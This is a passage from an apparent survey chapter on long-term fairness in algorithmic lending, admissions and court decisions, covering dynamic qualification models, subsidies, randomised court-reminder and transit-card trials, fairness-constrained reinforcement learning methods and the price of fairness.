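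Suppose an unqualified person in group 2 becomes qualified with probability 0.3 after an approval and 0.1 after a rejection, and $b$ is 0.1 either way. If a bank approves a quarter of the group's unqualified applicants, $a$ is 0.15 and the long-run qualified share is 60%. If a parity constraint makes the bank approve half of them, $a$ rises to 0.2 and the share to 67%. If the two probabilities are swapped, so that people are more likely to become qualified after a rejection than after an approval, the same constraint lowers $a$ from 0.25 to 0.2 and the share from 71% to 67%.

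Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for groups that have different transitions but whose equally qualified members have similar scores. Decision parity and recall parity never widen the long-run gap in qualification if the leg-up effect dominates, and never narrow it if lack of motivation dominates. Either constraint can also create a gap between groups that would reach the same qualified share under an unconstrained bank, and does so when their equally qualified members tend to have different scores. These results assume that only one long-run outcome is possible.

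Sometimes no lending policy can produce equality. Suppose $b$ is 0.1 for everyone, and $a$ ranges from 0.15 (everyone rejected) to 0.3 (everyone approved) in group 1, but only from 0.05 to 0.1 in group 2. The long-run share is then between 60% and 75% in group 1 and between 33% and 50% in group 2. Even a bank that approved everyone in group 2 and nobody in group 1 would leave a gap of 10 points. Zhang and colleagues give the general condition that the two ranges must overlap. If they don't, the designer has to change the transitions.

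They also prove that raising any of a group's chances of becoming or staying qualified always raises its long-run qualified share. This result applies to each group separately, and support for everyone can still widen the gap between groups. If $b$ is 0.1 in both groups and $a$ is 0.03 in group 1 and 0.01 in group 2, the long-run shares are 23% and 9%. A programme that doubles $a$ in both groups raises the shares to 38% and 17%, widening the gap from 14 to 21 percentage points.

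In their simulation with American credit scores, making approved but unqualified borrowers more likely to become qualified similarly increased inequality in some settings under recall parity. Decision parity generally led to equal repayment rates when black and white borrowers had the same transitions, but worse transitions for black borrowers reinforced the gap. The scores came from real data but the transitions were assumed, so the simulation doesn't show which effect dominates among actual borrowers.

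The share may also never settle at a long-run value. In a second simulation, based on reoffending data, the team tried 125 combinations of transitions for each type of dynamics. Under an unconstrained policy, the rates kept rising and falling in 29% of the combinations in which lack of motivation dominated.

### Paying people to become qualified

These transition probabilities summarise people's behaviour without explaining it. Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, instead let people decide whether to become qualified, for instance by training for a job. Being hired is worth $w$ to an applicant, and training costs $C$, which varies from person to person. If an employer hires a share TPR of the qualified applicants and a share FPR of the unqualified ones, a person trains when

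$$w\,(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})>C$$

An employer who hires everybody gives people no reason to train, and neither does one who hires nobody.

Suppose 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones pass the employer's test. A qualified employee earns the employer 1 and an unqualified one costs it 1. A job is worth 1 to applicants, and their training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the employer hires those who pass, training is worth $0.8-0.2=0.6$ to an applicant, so the 60% whose costs are below 0.6 train. Hiring those who pass is profitable if more than 20% of applicants are qualified. If more than 80% are qualified, the employer earns more by skipping the test and hiring everyone.

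Suppose the groups are equally large, and 60% of group 1 but only 10% of group 2 are qualified at the start. With one rule for all applicants, the employer sees that 35% are qualified overall and hires those who pass. In the next round, 60% of group 2 trains too. With separate rules, the employer sees that only 10% of group 2 is qualified and hires nobody from it. Nobody in group 2 then has a reason to train, so the group's qualified share falls to zero and stays there.

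Liu and colleagues show that separate rules can trap a group in this way only if even the best rule for that group makes mistakes, as rules based on real tests do. If each group has a rule that perfectly identifies its qualified people, but no single rule does so for both groups, separate rules leave every group at least as qualified as a common rule would. In a simulation with credit score data and evenly spread costs, separate rules raised qualification rates for white and Asian people and lowered them for black and Hispanic people, though by less than 3 points. With other cost distributions, the effect was much larger and depended on where the groups started.

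A subsidy lowers the cost of training. In the example, a grant of 0.1 to each group member who trains raises the share who train from 60% to 70%. Liu and colleagues prove that lower costs create a new equilibrium with a higher qualification rate, whether or not a perfect rule exists, but not that the group will reach it. With a grant of 0.3, 90% of people train, and the employer responds by hiring everyone. Then only the 30% whose costs the grant covers have a reason to train, so the employer goes back to the test, and 90% train again. The average over this cycle is 60%, the same as without a grant. The researchers saw such a cycle in their simulation, where lowering the black group's costs raised its qualification rate up to a point and then reduced it.

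A grant can also free a trapped group, even if it is only temporary. If the employer hires nobody from group 2 and a designer offers a grant of 0.25 for one round, a quarter of the group trains for the grant alone. Hiring those who pass the test then becomes profitable, and 60% of the group keeps training after the grant ends. In the model with fixed $a$ and $b$, a one-off gain faded because nothing else had changed. Whether the effect of temporary help lasts therefore depends on whether low qualification rates are themselves the reason people don't invest.

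Subsidies for one group may hurt another. If the employer must use one rule for everyone, a rise in group 2's qualification rate can lead it to adopt a rule that suits group 2 better but identifies qualified people in group 1 less reliably. In the simulation, large subsidies for the black group lowered investment in other groups. The model assumes that people can choose to become qualified, but Liu and colleagues note that a capable business owner may still default because of an economic shock.

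### Paying people to look qualified

The results are less encouraging when a subsidy helps people to raise a score without improving the quality that the score is supposed to measure. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies a college that, like the one in the admissions simulation, expects applicants to raise their test scores by paying for coaching. Coaching costs group 2 more, and the college must use one cutoff for everyone. Any mistakes it still makes favour group 1, because it admits some unqualified people from group 1 and rejects some qualified people from group 2.

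Hu and colleagues then let the college subsidise coaching for group 2, and find cases in which only the college benefits. For example, suppose applicants with a true score of at least 50 are qualified. To get a place, members of group 1 are willing to buy up to 30 extra points, but members of group 2 only 10. Group 1 has 10 applicants with a true score of 35 and 30 applicants with a true score of 45, all unqualified. Group 2 has 20 applicants with a true score of 55 and 40 applicants with a true score of 65, all qualified. Everyone else is far above or below these scores. The subsidy raises the limit for group 2 to 20 points.

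| Cutoff | Mistakes without the subsidy | Mistakes with the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 (all wrongly admitted from group 1) | 40 (all wrongly admitted from group 1) |
| 70 | 50 (30 wrongly admitted, 20 wrongly rejected) | 30 (all wrongly admitted from group 1) |
| 80 | 60 (all wrongly rejected from group 2) | 20 (all wrongly rejected from group 2) |

The college makes the fewest mistakes with a cutoff of 60 before the subsidy and 80 after it. No applicant is better off after the subsidy and the change in cutoff. In group 1, 40 people lose their places, as do the 20 people in group 2 with a score of 55. The 40 with a score of 65 used to get in without coaching, but now have to buy 15 points, which costs them three quarters of what a place is worth to them, even at the subsidised price.

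This outcome isn't inevitable, and Hu and colleagues also find that a subsidy can make the college's mistakes less one-sided. But a designer who wants to help group 2 would do better to subsidise the qualification itself. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025), which studies people who can respond to a rejection by either improving or manipulating their data, supports this. Its subsidy lowers the cost of genuine improvement but not of manipulation. As the subsidy grows, more people improve, and the difference between the groups' costs shrinks to zero. The difference in how many people improve is certain to shrink only once the subsidy is large enough. In practice, a single programme may lower both costs, since a test preparation course can teach useful material along with tricks for the exam.

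### College places across generations

When a college has a fixed number of places, admitting one person means rejecting another. Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, study how this affects two groups that start out identical. In their model, everyone is either qualified or unqualified. The college has places for a share $\alpha$ of the population and admits qualified people first, in equal proportions from both groups. A person who attends is qualified in the next generation with probability $p$. A qualified person who doesn't get in stays qualified with a much lower probability, and an unqualified person who doesn't get in stays unqualified.

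On average, the qualified share in both groups settles at $\alpha p$, which is 27% if the college has places for 30% of people and $p$ is 0.9. But chance keeps creating gaps between the groups. In simulations with 100 people per group and places for 10% of the population, the largest gap over 100 generations averaged roughly 10 percentage points, compared with a long-run qualified share of only 9%. Chance matters less with larger groups or more places.

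A gap that arises by luck also takes time to close. Near parity, the model's equations imply that it shrinks in each generation by the factor

$$\frac{p(1-\alpha)}{1-\alpha p}$$

An accidental lead lasts longer when college more reliably makes people qualified. With college places for 30% of people, halving the gap takes about five generations when $p=0.9$ and 48 when $p=0.99$.

In a second version of the model, the group that is ahead gets a small extra advantage, as when people help members of their own group to find jobs. Those in the leading group who don't attend college become or stay qualified with an additional probability $\epsilon$. Parity then no longer returns. If $\epsilon$ is at least

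$$\frac{2\alpha(1-p)}{1-2\alpha}$$

the trailing group eventually has no qualified members and no college places at all. (This formula assumes that qualified people who are rejected would otherwise lose their status.)

Adding places makes this outcome less likely. With $p=0.9$, the threshold for $\epsilon$ is 0.15 if the college has places for 30% of people and 0.4 if it has places for 40%. Below the threshold, extra places narrow the gap without closing it. With $\epsilon=0.03$, solving the equations gives long-run qualified shares of about 35% and 20% with the smaller college, and 42% and 31% with the larger one. Pokharel and colleagues found the same pattern in a richer simulation with continuous ability scores. Even a small advantage gave the leading group about 60% of admissions, and added capacity reduced its lead but didn't eliminate it.

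A designer may therefore have to repeat a programme that has equalised the groups, even if admissions are fair in every generation. The researchers acknowledge that chance alone matters little for a national university system, but it matters more for promotions within a firm or fellowships with few winners. The model also assumes that the college measures qualification perfectly and that demand never affects the number of places.

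### Choosing changes within a tolerance

So far the designer has had one change in mind. With many possible changes, the choice becomes a problem with two levels, because the agent will adapt its policy to whatever environment the designer creates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Design Games*, write it as

$$\max_\theta\;O(\pi_\theta,\theta)\quad\text{where }\pi_\theta\text{ maximises the agent's return in environment }\theta$$

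Here $\theta$ stands for the settings of the environment, such as its transition probabilities, and $O$ for the designer's objective. They tested the idea on mazes, where the designer tried to make the agent's shortest path as long as possible.

That formula doesn't protect the agent's interests, and a bank might resist a change that cost it too much. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) let the designer change the environment only if the agent's return stays within a set tolerance of its original value. They developed the method for side effects such as a robot dirtying a rug as it pushes a box across the room, but a designer could apply it to lending by treating the state gap as the harm.

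Suppose a bank earns 100 and the regulator will accept a fall of at most 5 in those earnings. The regulator values each point of the state gap at 1. A cap on interest rates for group 2 costs the regulator 1 and would close 7 points of the gap if the bank kept its current policy. Coaching for borrowers costs 3 and would close 5 points. The regulator tries the cap first because its net benefit is 6, compared with 2 for coaching. The bank then finds its best policy under the cap but earns only 90, so the regulator withdraws the cap and tries coaching. If the bank now earns 98 and the gap has narrowed, coaching stays. The procedure ends when the remaining harm is small enough or no other change is worth its cost.

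Some changes to the environment leave the agent's policy unchanged. A protective sheet over the rug prevents the damage, and the robot takes the same route as before. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein prove that the policy stays the same whenever the change affects only features on which the policy doesn't depend. Help for borrowers could have a similar advantage if it raised their scores without changing what a given score implies about repayment. The bank could keep its cutoff, and more people in group 2 would meet it.

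In the box-pushing simulation, the designer needed to see at most five of the robot's runs to find a change that avoided all the damage without reducing the robot's performance. In a driving simulation where fast cars hit potholes, allowing a tolerance of 15% for both the agent's loss and the remaining harm reduced the damage considerably. These environments are small grids with at most 24 possible changes, and the designer can undo any change that fails. A regulator can withdraw an interest cap, but can't restore the credit scores of people who were refused loans while it was in force.

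### Court reminders and transit cards

Court attendance is one area where researchers have changed people's circumstances and measured the results. In *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial with 5,709 clients of the Santa Clara County public defender, the office whose records they had used to simulate free rides to court. About half got text messages in English, Spanish or Vietnamese seven days, three days and one day before each court date, and the rest got none.

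At the first court date, judges issued arrest warrants for 12.1% of the clients without reminders and 9.7% of those with them. Over the whole trial, 20.7% and 17.6% received at least one warrant. In the *Science Advances* version, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues (2025) report that the share jailed for missing court fell from 6.6% to 5.2%. The true effect is probably slightly larger, because clients without reminders in the first phase of the trial began to receive them when it ended.

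The trial is strong evidence that reminders help, but it doesn't show how they affect gaps between groups, because the team didn't report effects separately by race. If reminders prevent a fifth of warrants in every group, a group with a warrant rate of 20% falls to 16% and one with a rate of 10% falls to 8%, so the gap narrows from 10 points to 8. If reminders work less well for the group that misses court more often, the gap could widen.

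The trial also excluded about a third of eligible clients because the office had no mobile number for them. Clients with a number had a similar racial mix to all clients, with slightly more Hispanic people. But 25% of all clients had no recorded home address, compared with 14% of those with a number. Reminders may therefore miss many of the people with the least stable lives.

The evidence for transport help is weaker. *Can transportation subsidies reduce failures to appear in criminal court?* (Brough, Freedman and colleagues, 2022) reports a Seattle trial that gave public transit cards on randomly chosen days to defendants being released from jail. The cards first carried $15 of credit, and later two to three months of free travel. The pandemic ended the trial after it had enrolled 468 of a planned 4,000 people. People with the longer passes averaged almost one trip a day in the first month.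 Yet 47% of defendants with either kind of card missed their first pretrial hearing, compared with 42% of those without a card.

The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to rule out a fall of up to 6 percentage points, or 15 points for the longer passes. The result still makes a large benefit from transit cards unlikely. It also casts some doubt on the simulated ride programme, which assumed that everyone who gets a ride appears in court, though a car at the door removes more obstacles than a bus pass. Brough and colleagues didn't report effects by race either.

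### Who pays

The reminders cost about 60 cents per client per case, or roughly $25 for each warrant avoided at a first court date. Brough and colleagues estimate that transit cards cost about $50 per defendant, and at least $900 for each missed hearing avoided, even if the true effect is as large as is plausible. The transit authority bears most of this cost in lost fares.

Whether such spending pays for itself depends on which costs are counted. Brough and colleagues cite an estimate that a missed hearing costs a court $454 in staff time. Dane County, Wisconsin, cites a 2025 estimate of $1,496, which also includes locating people and possible jail time. If a warrant follows, the person bears a further cost of about $1,350. Reminders look worthwhile on either estimate of the government's costs. Transit cards could save the government money only on the higher estimate, and only if their effect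 is close to the largest that the trial's results allow. The savings may also go to a different budget from the one that pays. The Nation (2026) describes a nonprofit that uses state grants to drive defendants to court, while the courts and jails benefit.

Most of the models leave out the cost of these interventions. Zhang and colleagues treat transition probabilities as something a designer can simply raise, and Liu and colleagues lower the cost of training without asking who pays the difference. In the model at the start of this section, suppose that keeping group 2's $a$ at 0.3 costs 1 per unqualified person per period. For a group of 100, the programme costs 50 in the first period and settles at 25 per period, with 25 more people qualified than there would be without it. The designer has to keep paying because the group drifts back towards 50% qualified if the programme ends.

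Saisubramanian and Zilberstein subtract the cost of each change from its benefit, and they assume that the system's user normally pays. In their surveys, 74% of respondents were willing to put down a protective sheet for a household robot, and 64% of those would buy it themselves for $10. Asking users to pay makes less sense in lending, where the people who would benefit from a change are often the least able to afford it.

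The models also leave out people who don't take part. If the number of jobs is fixed, training more of group 2 may move jobs from one group to the other without adding any. This narrows the gap but helps fewer people than the qualification rate suggests. It can't happen in Liu and colleagues' model, where the employer can hire everyone it considers qualified. A programme open to all of group 2 may also mainly attract those who were already closest to qualifying, so its effect would be smaller than a model with the same $a$ for everybody predicts.

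## What each approach costs and what it guarantees

A designer usually learns only afterwards whether a training programme has narrowed the gap between two groups by ten points or by one, and the same is true of most changes to the reward. A constraint sets the largest acceptable gap in advance. Some algorithms provably keep the gap within this limit, or close to it, even while the bank is still learning how its applicants behave. But these proofs need strong assumptions, and staying within the limit can cost the bank a lot of profit.

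### Limits that hold during learning

A bank that learns by trial and error will normally try some unfair policies. Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, designed an algorithm that avoids this. Learning proceeds in episodes of a fixed number of rounds. The bank maximises its own return, but in every episode the groups' expected returns may differ by at most $\epsilon$. In lending, the groups' returns are those of the applicants, counted as 1 per loan.

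The algorithm estimates a range of plausible returns for each group under each policy. It allows a policy only if the top of each group's range is no more than $\epsilon$ above the bottom of the other's. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.10 loans per applicant, and a policy would plausibly give group 1 between 0.60 and 0.66 and group 2 between 0.54 and 0.62. The midpoints differ by only 0.05, but the gap could be as large as 0.12, so the bank can't use the policy yet. More data might narrow the ranges to 0.62–0.64 and 0.57–0.59, which would reduce the largest plausible gap to 0.07 and allow the bank to use the policy.

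Until the ranges are narrow enough, the bank uses a policy that the designer already knows keeps the gap strictly below the limit, such as approving everyone. Satija and colleagues prove that, with a probability as close to 100% as the designer likes, the bank never uses a policy that exceeds the limit. The bank's total loss compared with the best fair policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so its average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

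The starting policy may be expensive, since approving everyone can cost a bank a lot. The proof requires that the number of states be limited and that the dynamics stay the same from one episode to the next. It covers only expected returns, so chance can still produce a larger gap among the actual applicants in an episode. For neural networks, Satija and colleagues offer only approximate versions. In one test, where two groups of simulated agents navigated a maze, the starting policy was unfair, and the gap exceeded the limit until later in training.

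Yin and colleagues accept some fairness violations but don't need a starting policy known to be fair. In their model, the state is the whole population and an action is a set of cutoffs for the groups. Their algorithm adjusts the weight on fairness after each episode, as Lagrangian methods do. With high probability, both the total loss of reward and the total violation after $K$ episodes are at most proportional to $\sqrt K$. The bound on the average violation per episode therefore halves when the number of episodes quadruples.

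This total is a net figure, because an episode well within the limit offsets one that exceeds it. That may be little comfort to the people who applied in the bad episode. The proof also assumes that:

- some policy meets the limit with room to spare;
- the bank can observe the full state of the population;
- the dynamics don't change over time;
- the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known set of features.

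The last assumption is especially hard to satisfy. In their experiments, Yin and colleagues trained a neural network to find features that satisfy it approximately. They also warn that real populations may violate the assumptions.

Both guarantees apply to totals over an episode. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, Deng, Sun and colleagues (2023) instead require parity in every round and prove that violations shrink towards zero as the number of episodes grows.

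### Many overlapping groups

A bank can treat women and men equally, and black and white applicants equally, but still treat black women worse than everyone else. With 20 yes-or-no characteristics, there are more than a million combinations to check. In *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this problem that requires a minimum return for every group instead of parity between groups.

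The method is a repeated game between a learner and a regulator. In each round, the regulator finds the group furthest below its minimum and adds a bonus to that group's rewards. The learner then finds the best policy for the new rewards. The result is a random mix of all the policies the learner has used. Eaton and colleagues prove that this mix comes close to the best possible one, and that the number of steps needed grows moderately with the number of characteristics, not with the number of their combinations.

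The guarantees assume that the learner can solve any ordinary reinforcement learning problem and that the regulator can find the worst-off group efficiently. When there are many states, the proof also requires a small set of examples that distinguishes any two groups. Such a set exists when groups are defined by combinations of yes-or-no characteristics. For arbitrary groups, a simpler version of the algorithm eventually reaches the right answer, but it may be very slow.

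The guarantee applies to the average over the mix. In the earlier example of a bank with one loan per period, the regulator's bonuses lead the learner to choose "lend only to A" in some steps and "lend only to B" in others. To use the mix, the bank tosses a coin once and lends to the same group for the whole episode. Each group gets half of the loans on average, but in any one episode one of them gets none. Eaton and colleagues describe a fix that counts every policy's shortfall and ignores surpluses, so that a surplus under one policy can't offset a shortfall under another. But such a shortfall isn't a sum of per-step rewards, which probably makes the learner's task harder.

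The minimum also applies to a group's total return, not its return per member. A group that makes up 1% of applicants can't get many loans in total, however well the bank treats it. A common minimum would therefore be easy to meet for large groups or impossible for small ones, so a designer would need to set a separate minimum for each group. The experiments used a small network with three groups, so they don't show how well the method works with thousands.

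### Three ways to build fairness into PPO

Most practical methods have no such proofs and modify a standard algorithm, usually PPO. PPO estimates the *advantage* of each decision, which is how much more return it brings than the policy's average decision in the same state. It then makes decisions with a positive advantage more likely. Lagrangian PPO, A-PPO and ELBERT-PO each add fairness in a different way. None did better than Bisimulator on recall in the earlier comparison.

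Lagrangian PPO subtracts a multiple of the gap's excess over the limit from the return and, like other Lagrangian methods, adjusts the multiplier during training. Satija and colleagues tested a version of this method and note that its worst-case violation of the limit is still an open question.

*Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) introduced A-PPO, which subtracts two penalties from the advantage. The first applies if the gap between groups already exceeds a threshold, and the second applies if the gap then grows. The first is the same for every decision in a given state, so it should largely cancel out in training. The second probably accounts for most of the method's effect, but it is based only on how the gap changes over the next step.

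Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, criticise this short horizon. Their method, ELBERT-PO, compares totals over the whole period. For recall parity, $S_g$ is the expected number of loans to reliable applicants in group $g$, and $D_g$ is the expected number of reliable applicants. ELBERT-PO maximises

$$J(\pi)-\alpha\left(\frac{S_1}{D_1}-\frac{S_2}{D_2}\right)^2$$

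Because a ratio of totals isn't a sum of per-step rewards, Xu and colleagues use calculus to work out how each decision would change the ratios, and they include the result in the advantage. If group 2 is behind, a loan to a reliable applicant in that group gets a higher advantage.

The ratio can also improve because fewer applicants are reliable. Suppose 60 of the 100 reliable applicants in group 2 get loans. If 20 of the other 40 run into financial trouble and are no longer reliable, the group's recall rises from 60% to 75% even though it receives no more loans. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a designer may need to control the number of qualified applicants separately, and show that their method still works with an extra term for this.

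ELBERT-PO uses a fixed weight $\alpha$, which makes it a penalty on the whole policy rather than a constraint, although the literature often calls all three methods constrained. A-PPO has several weights and a threshold to tune. Neither comes with a proof that the final policy meets a given limit.

Both teams also tested simply subtracting from the reward any amount by which the gap so far exceeds a threshold. In Yu and colleagues' tests, this did about as well as A-PPO in a vaccination task, slightly worse in lending, and clearly worse when the agent had to monitor ten sites with only six units of attention. Constrained policy optimisation, a standard constrained algorithm, was one of the fairest methods in lending but failed to make a profit, and it took two to three times as long to train in the monitoring task.

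In Xu and colleagues' lending test, ELBERT-PO's recall gap was 0.02, less than a quarter of the gap under either A-PPO or the changed reward. In a harder version of the vaccination task, the policy trained with the changed reward had as small a gap as ELBERT-PO but earned much less. A fairness term in the reward seems adequate for simple tasks and less reliable for difficult ones. Each team's method did best overall in that team's own tests, so the exact rankings are somewhat uncertain.

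Changing the reward can also provide a guarantee. *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards* (Blandin and Kash, 2024) combines separate rewards for the decision-maker's utility, the groups' qualification and the difference in qualification between them. With suitable settings, the method is guaranteed to respect a "no-harm" principle, which is different from guaranteeing a limit on the gap.

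### The price of fairness

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, ask how much profit a limit on the state gap can cost. They define the price of fairness as

$$\text{PoF}=\max_I\left(1-\frac{\text{Fair-OPT}(I)}{\text{OPT}(I)}\right)$$

where $I$ stands for a particular population and set of payoffs, OPT is the highest possible profit, and Fair-OPT is the highest profit that keeps the difference between the groups' average scores within $\alpha$. In the first lending example, the bank earned 120 without any limit and can earn at most 80 if the state gap must not grow, so fairness costs a third of the profit in that case. The price of fairness is the largest such share over all possible cases.

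Jabbari and Wang prove that the price for a single round is at least $1-O(\alpha)$. In the worst case, a bank that must make the groups' averages almost equal loses almost all of its profit. This can happen even when the groups are nearly identical and the bank refuses to make loans that both lose money and lower scores.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 990 have such low scores that a loan would lose the bank money and hurt them. The other ten are excellent borrowers in group 1 but as weak as the rest in group 2. The groups differ in only 1% of their members, but if the gap between their average scores is already at the limit, any loan to the ten good borrowers is likely to widen it, so the bank can't lend at all. Real populations are rarely this extreme, and in experiments with American credit scores, the cost fell to zero once the allowed gap was large enough.

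Over many rounds, the loss can be much smaller because scores have a ceiling. Suppose a bank lends to everyone whose score would rise on average with a loan, even if it loses money on some of them at first. Borrowers' scores in both groups tend to rise towards the maximum, which closes the gap between the groups and leaves the bank with the most profitable customers possible.

Jabbari and Wang prove two versions of this. In the first, the bank keeps lending to people who have repaid every loan so far. Let $\beta$ be a number of points by which group 1 leads because of people whom loans help. With at least 99% probability, the gap eventually shrinks by at least $\beta/2$. The price of fairness also approaches a small value that depends on the default rate, but only if the tolerance is large enough to cover $\beta$ and the scores of people whom loans would harm. The theorem therefore does not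 cover exact equality.

The theorem's main assumption is that everyone helped by loans has a default probability of at most $\beta/(N x_{\max})$, where $x_{\max}$ is the top score and $N$ is a large constant. If the top score is 100, $\beta$ is 5 and $N$ is only 10, the limit is 0.5%. At that rate, a loan loses money on average only if a default costs the bank about 200 times as much as a repayment earns. The theorem therefore rarely applies to the borrowers for whom patience matters most, those who are risky now but would improve with loans.

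The second version allows higher default rates, but the bank must lend to each person many times before updating that person's score. With 100 rounds, and scores that rise two points for a repayment and fall one for a default, the bank must make about 70 loans per person in each round. The price of fairness is then zero with high probability, again for a large enough tolerance. The theorem also assumes that the average score change is a positive whole number at every score. Read literally, this means that loans harm nobody on average.

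In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, a bank that lent wherever scores would grow ended with a smaller gap than one that maximised each round's profit. It also earned more in total than that bank, and more than two banks that limited the gap in every round. The simulation's repayment probabilities violated one of the first theorem's assumptions, so these findings give some reason to expect similar results under weaker assumptions.

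These results suggest that investing in borrowers can be cheaper than enforcing parity in each round. But the bank must be able to absorb the early losses and have enough capital to lend to everyone who would benefit. The theorems also concern the gap at the end of the period and don't limit it before then.

### When a fairer policy becomes better for the bank

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, find that a fairer policy can pay off after just one change in the population. They start with policies that minimise

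$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{bank's loss}+\lambda\times\text{unfairness}$$

on past data, where $\lambda$ is the weight on fairness. The bank uses one of these policies, its decisions change people's scores, and it then applies the same policy again. Valdrighi and colleagues ask when a higher weight would have left the bank and the applicants at least as well off in the second round, and one of them better off.

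The bank in the earlier example earns 1 from a repayment and loses 4 from a default, so it breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. If a borrower at this point repays, their chance of repaying the next loan might rise to 85%, and that loan would earn 0.25 on average. If the borrower defaults, the bank can reject the next application and lose nothing more. The first loan therefore adds $0.8\times0.25=0.2$ to the bank's expected profit in the second round. Lending to someone slightly below the break-even point loses a little on average in the first round but adds almost 0.2 in the second.

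Valdrighi and colleagues prove a general version for "Rawlsian" fairness, here meaning low rejections in the group that suffers most from them. If lending at the break-even point leaves a disadvantaged applicant in a better state for the bank than rejection would, every weight below some positive minimum is a poor choice, because a higher weight would be at least as good for both sides and better for one. When the bank's loss is based on profit, the result holds if repaying a loan makes people more likely to repay the next one.

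The result is weaker for "egalitarian" fairness, which means equal rates in both groups. A bank can equalise rates by rejecting good applicants from the advantaged group, but it then also loses their future business. In that case, the bank benefits only if its gains from the disadvantaged group exceed these losses.

The test used credit scores and repayment rates for white and black Americans, who made up 88% and 12% of the data. A default cost the bank five times as much as a repayment earned and lowered the borrower's score by 150 points. The simulation varied how much a repayment raised the score.

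| Score gain from a repayment | Weights below this value are poor choices | Cutoff for black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 points | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 points | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 points | 0.27 | about 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the cutoff for black applicants was about 655. The cutoff for white applicants did not change across the three weights. Under egalitarian fairness, by contrast, when a repayment raised the score by 75 points, the bank did best in the second round if it put no weight on fairness. The cutoff for white applicants rose from around 600 to 700 as the weight approached 0.4, and the losses from the larger group exceeded the gains from the smaller one.

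These comparisons count only the second round. The bank's first-round losses are tiny for applicants near the break-even point, so a small weight on fairness should still be profitable over both rounds. The losses grow quickly for applicants further below that point, and including them would probably give lower minimum weights than those in the table. The score changes are also assumed, because the data record who repaid but not how a loan would have changed a rejected person's prospects.

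The bank's loss can also fall because people become less creditworthy. This happens when the loss counts mistakes instead of money, so that rejecting someone who would have repaid counts the same as lending to someone who defaults. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 45% chance of repaying. If the bank rejects them all, it makes an average of 45 mistakes per round. If it lends to them all, about 55 default. Suppose the chance of repaying then drops to 10% for those 55 and stays at 45% for the rest. In the next round, the bank rejects the 55 and lends to the other 45. It now makes only about 30 mistakes, even though the group's average chance of repaying has fallen from 45% to 26%.

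Valdrighi and colleagues found this effect in a simulation where scores could fall after a default but never rise. As the weight on fairness increased, black applicants' average qualification fell and the bank's accuracy improved, but its profit did not. To know whether a fairer policy has helped people, a designer therefore has to measure their condition directly rather than infer it from the bank's accuracy.

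### Constraints, rewards and environments compared

All three approaches rely on some stability in how people respond to decisions. Satija and colleagues' algorithm, for example, estimates returns from all past episodes. If the economy changes after 10,000 episodes, the next 1,000 make up only an eleventh of the data, and the algorithm may accept a policy that was fair before the change but no longer is.

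In the table, P marks claims based on a proof (under its assumptions), S those based on simulations, and R those based on reasoning.

| | Constraint on the policy | Changed reward | Changed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer must know | People's groups and how to measure the gap (R). To rule out violations during learning, also a fair starting policy (P). | How the decision-maker will respond to the reward. To hit a target with a fixed weight, also how profitable each group is (R). | How people will respond to the help, and how the decision-maker will respond to them (R). |
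| Who must cooperate | The decision-maker, who has to accept the limit and often a special algorithm (R). | Whoever pays the bonus. The decision-maker only has to maximise its reward (R). | Whoever funds the programme, and the people it is for. The decision-maker can keep its algorithm (R). |
| What it guarantees | Depending on the method, no violations, a bound on net violations, or minimum returns on average over a mix of policies (P). A-PPO and ELBERT-PO only tend to reduce gaps (S). | A fixed bonus may miss the target however well one chooses it, while one that follows the shortfall meets it in the long run (P). Learned corrections can reduce gaps (S). | Better chances of becoming or staying qualified raise a group's long-run qualified share (P). The gap can still grow if other groups gain more (R). |
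| What happens if the dynamics shift | The proof no longer applies, but anyone who measures the gap can see a violation (R). | The same weight can produce a larger gap without breaking any rule (R). | The same programme may help less or become unnecessary (R). |
| Who bears the cost | The decision-maker, through lower profit (P for the worst case). Better-off groups may also lose (S). | Whoever pays the bonus, or the decision-maker if the change is a penalty (R). | The funder, and sometimes people who compete for a fixed number of places (R). |

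In Satija and colleagues' maze test, the larger agents were worse off because they needed a longer route to the goal. The fair algorithms held back the smaller agents' learning until the larger ones reached the goal consistently, which Satija and colleagues regard as a limitation. They suggest that a designer who can pay to change part of the environment should look for a combination of environment and policy in which every group does well. This is harder because each change to the environment can make the algorithm's past experience obsolete. The designer would then need stronger assumptions to rule out fairness violations during learning, or would have to tolerate some while the algorithm learns again.

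## When the environment cannot be modified

Many designers cannot change what happens to people after a decision. A banking regulator doesn't set wages, and a college that buys prediction software can't look inside it. Their remaining options depend on the obstacle.

| Obstacle | Example | What the designer can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else controls the dynamics | Employers' wages determine whether borrowers can repay | The decision-maker's reward, usually within a budget |
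| Nobody knows the dynamics | A bank enters a market where it has never lent | The policy, through cautious trial and error |
| Only past records exist | A clinic can't experiment on its patients | The data from which an algorithm learns |
| A vendor owns the system | A college buys software that predicts who will drop out | The system's outputs, the help that follows them, and the next contract |

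### Paying the decision-maker from a limited budget

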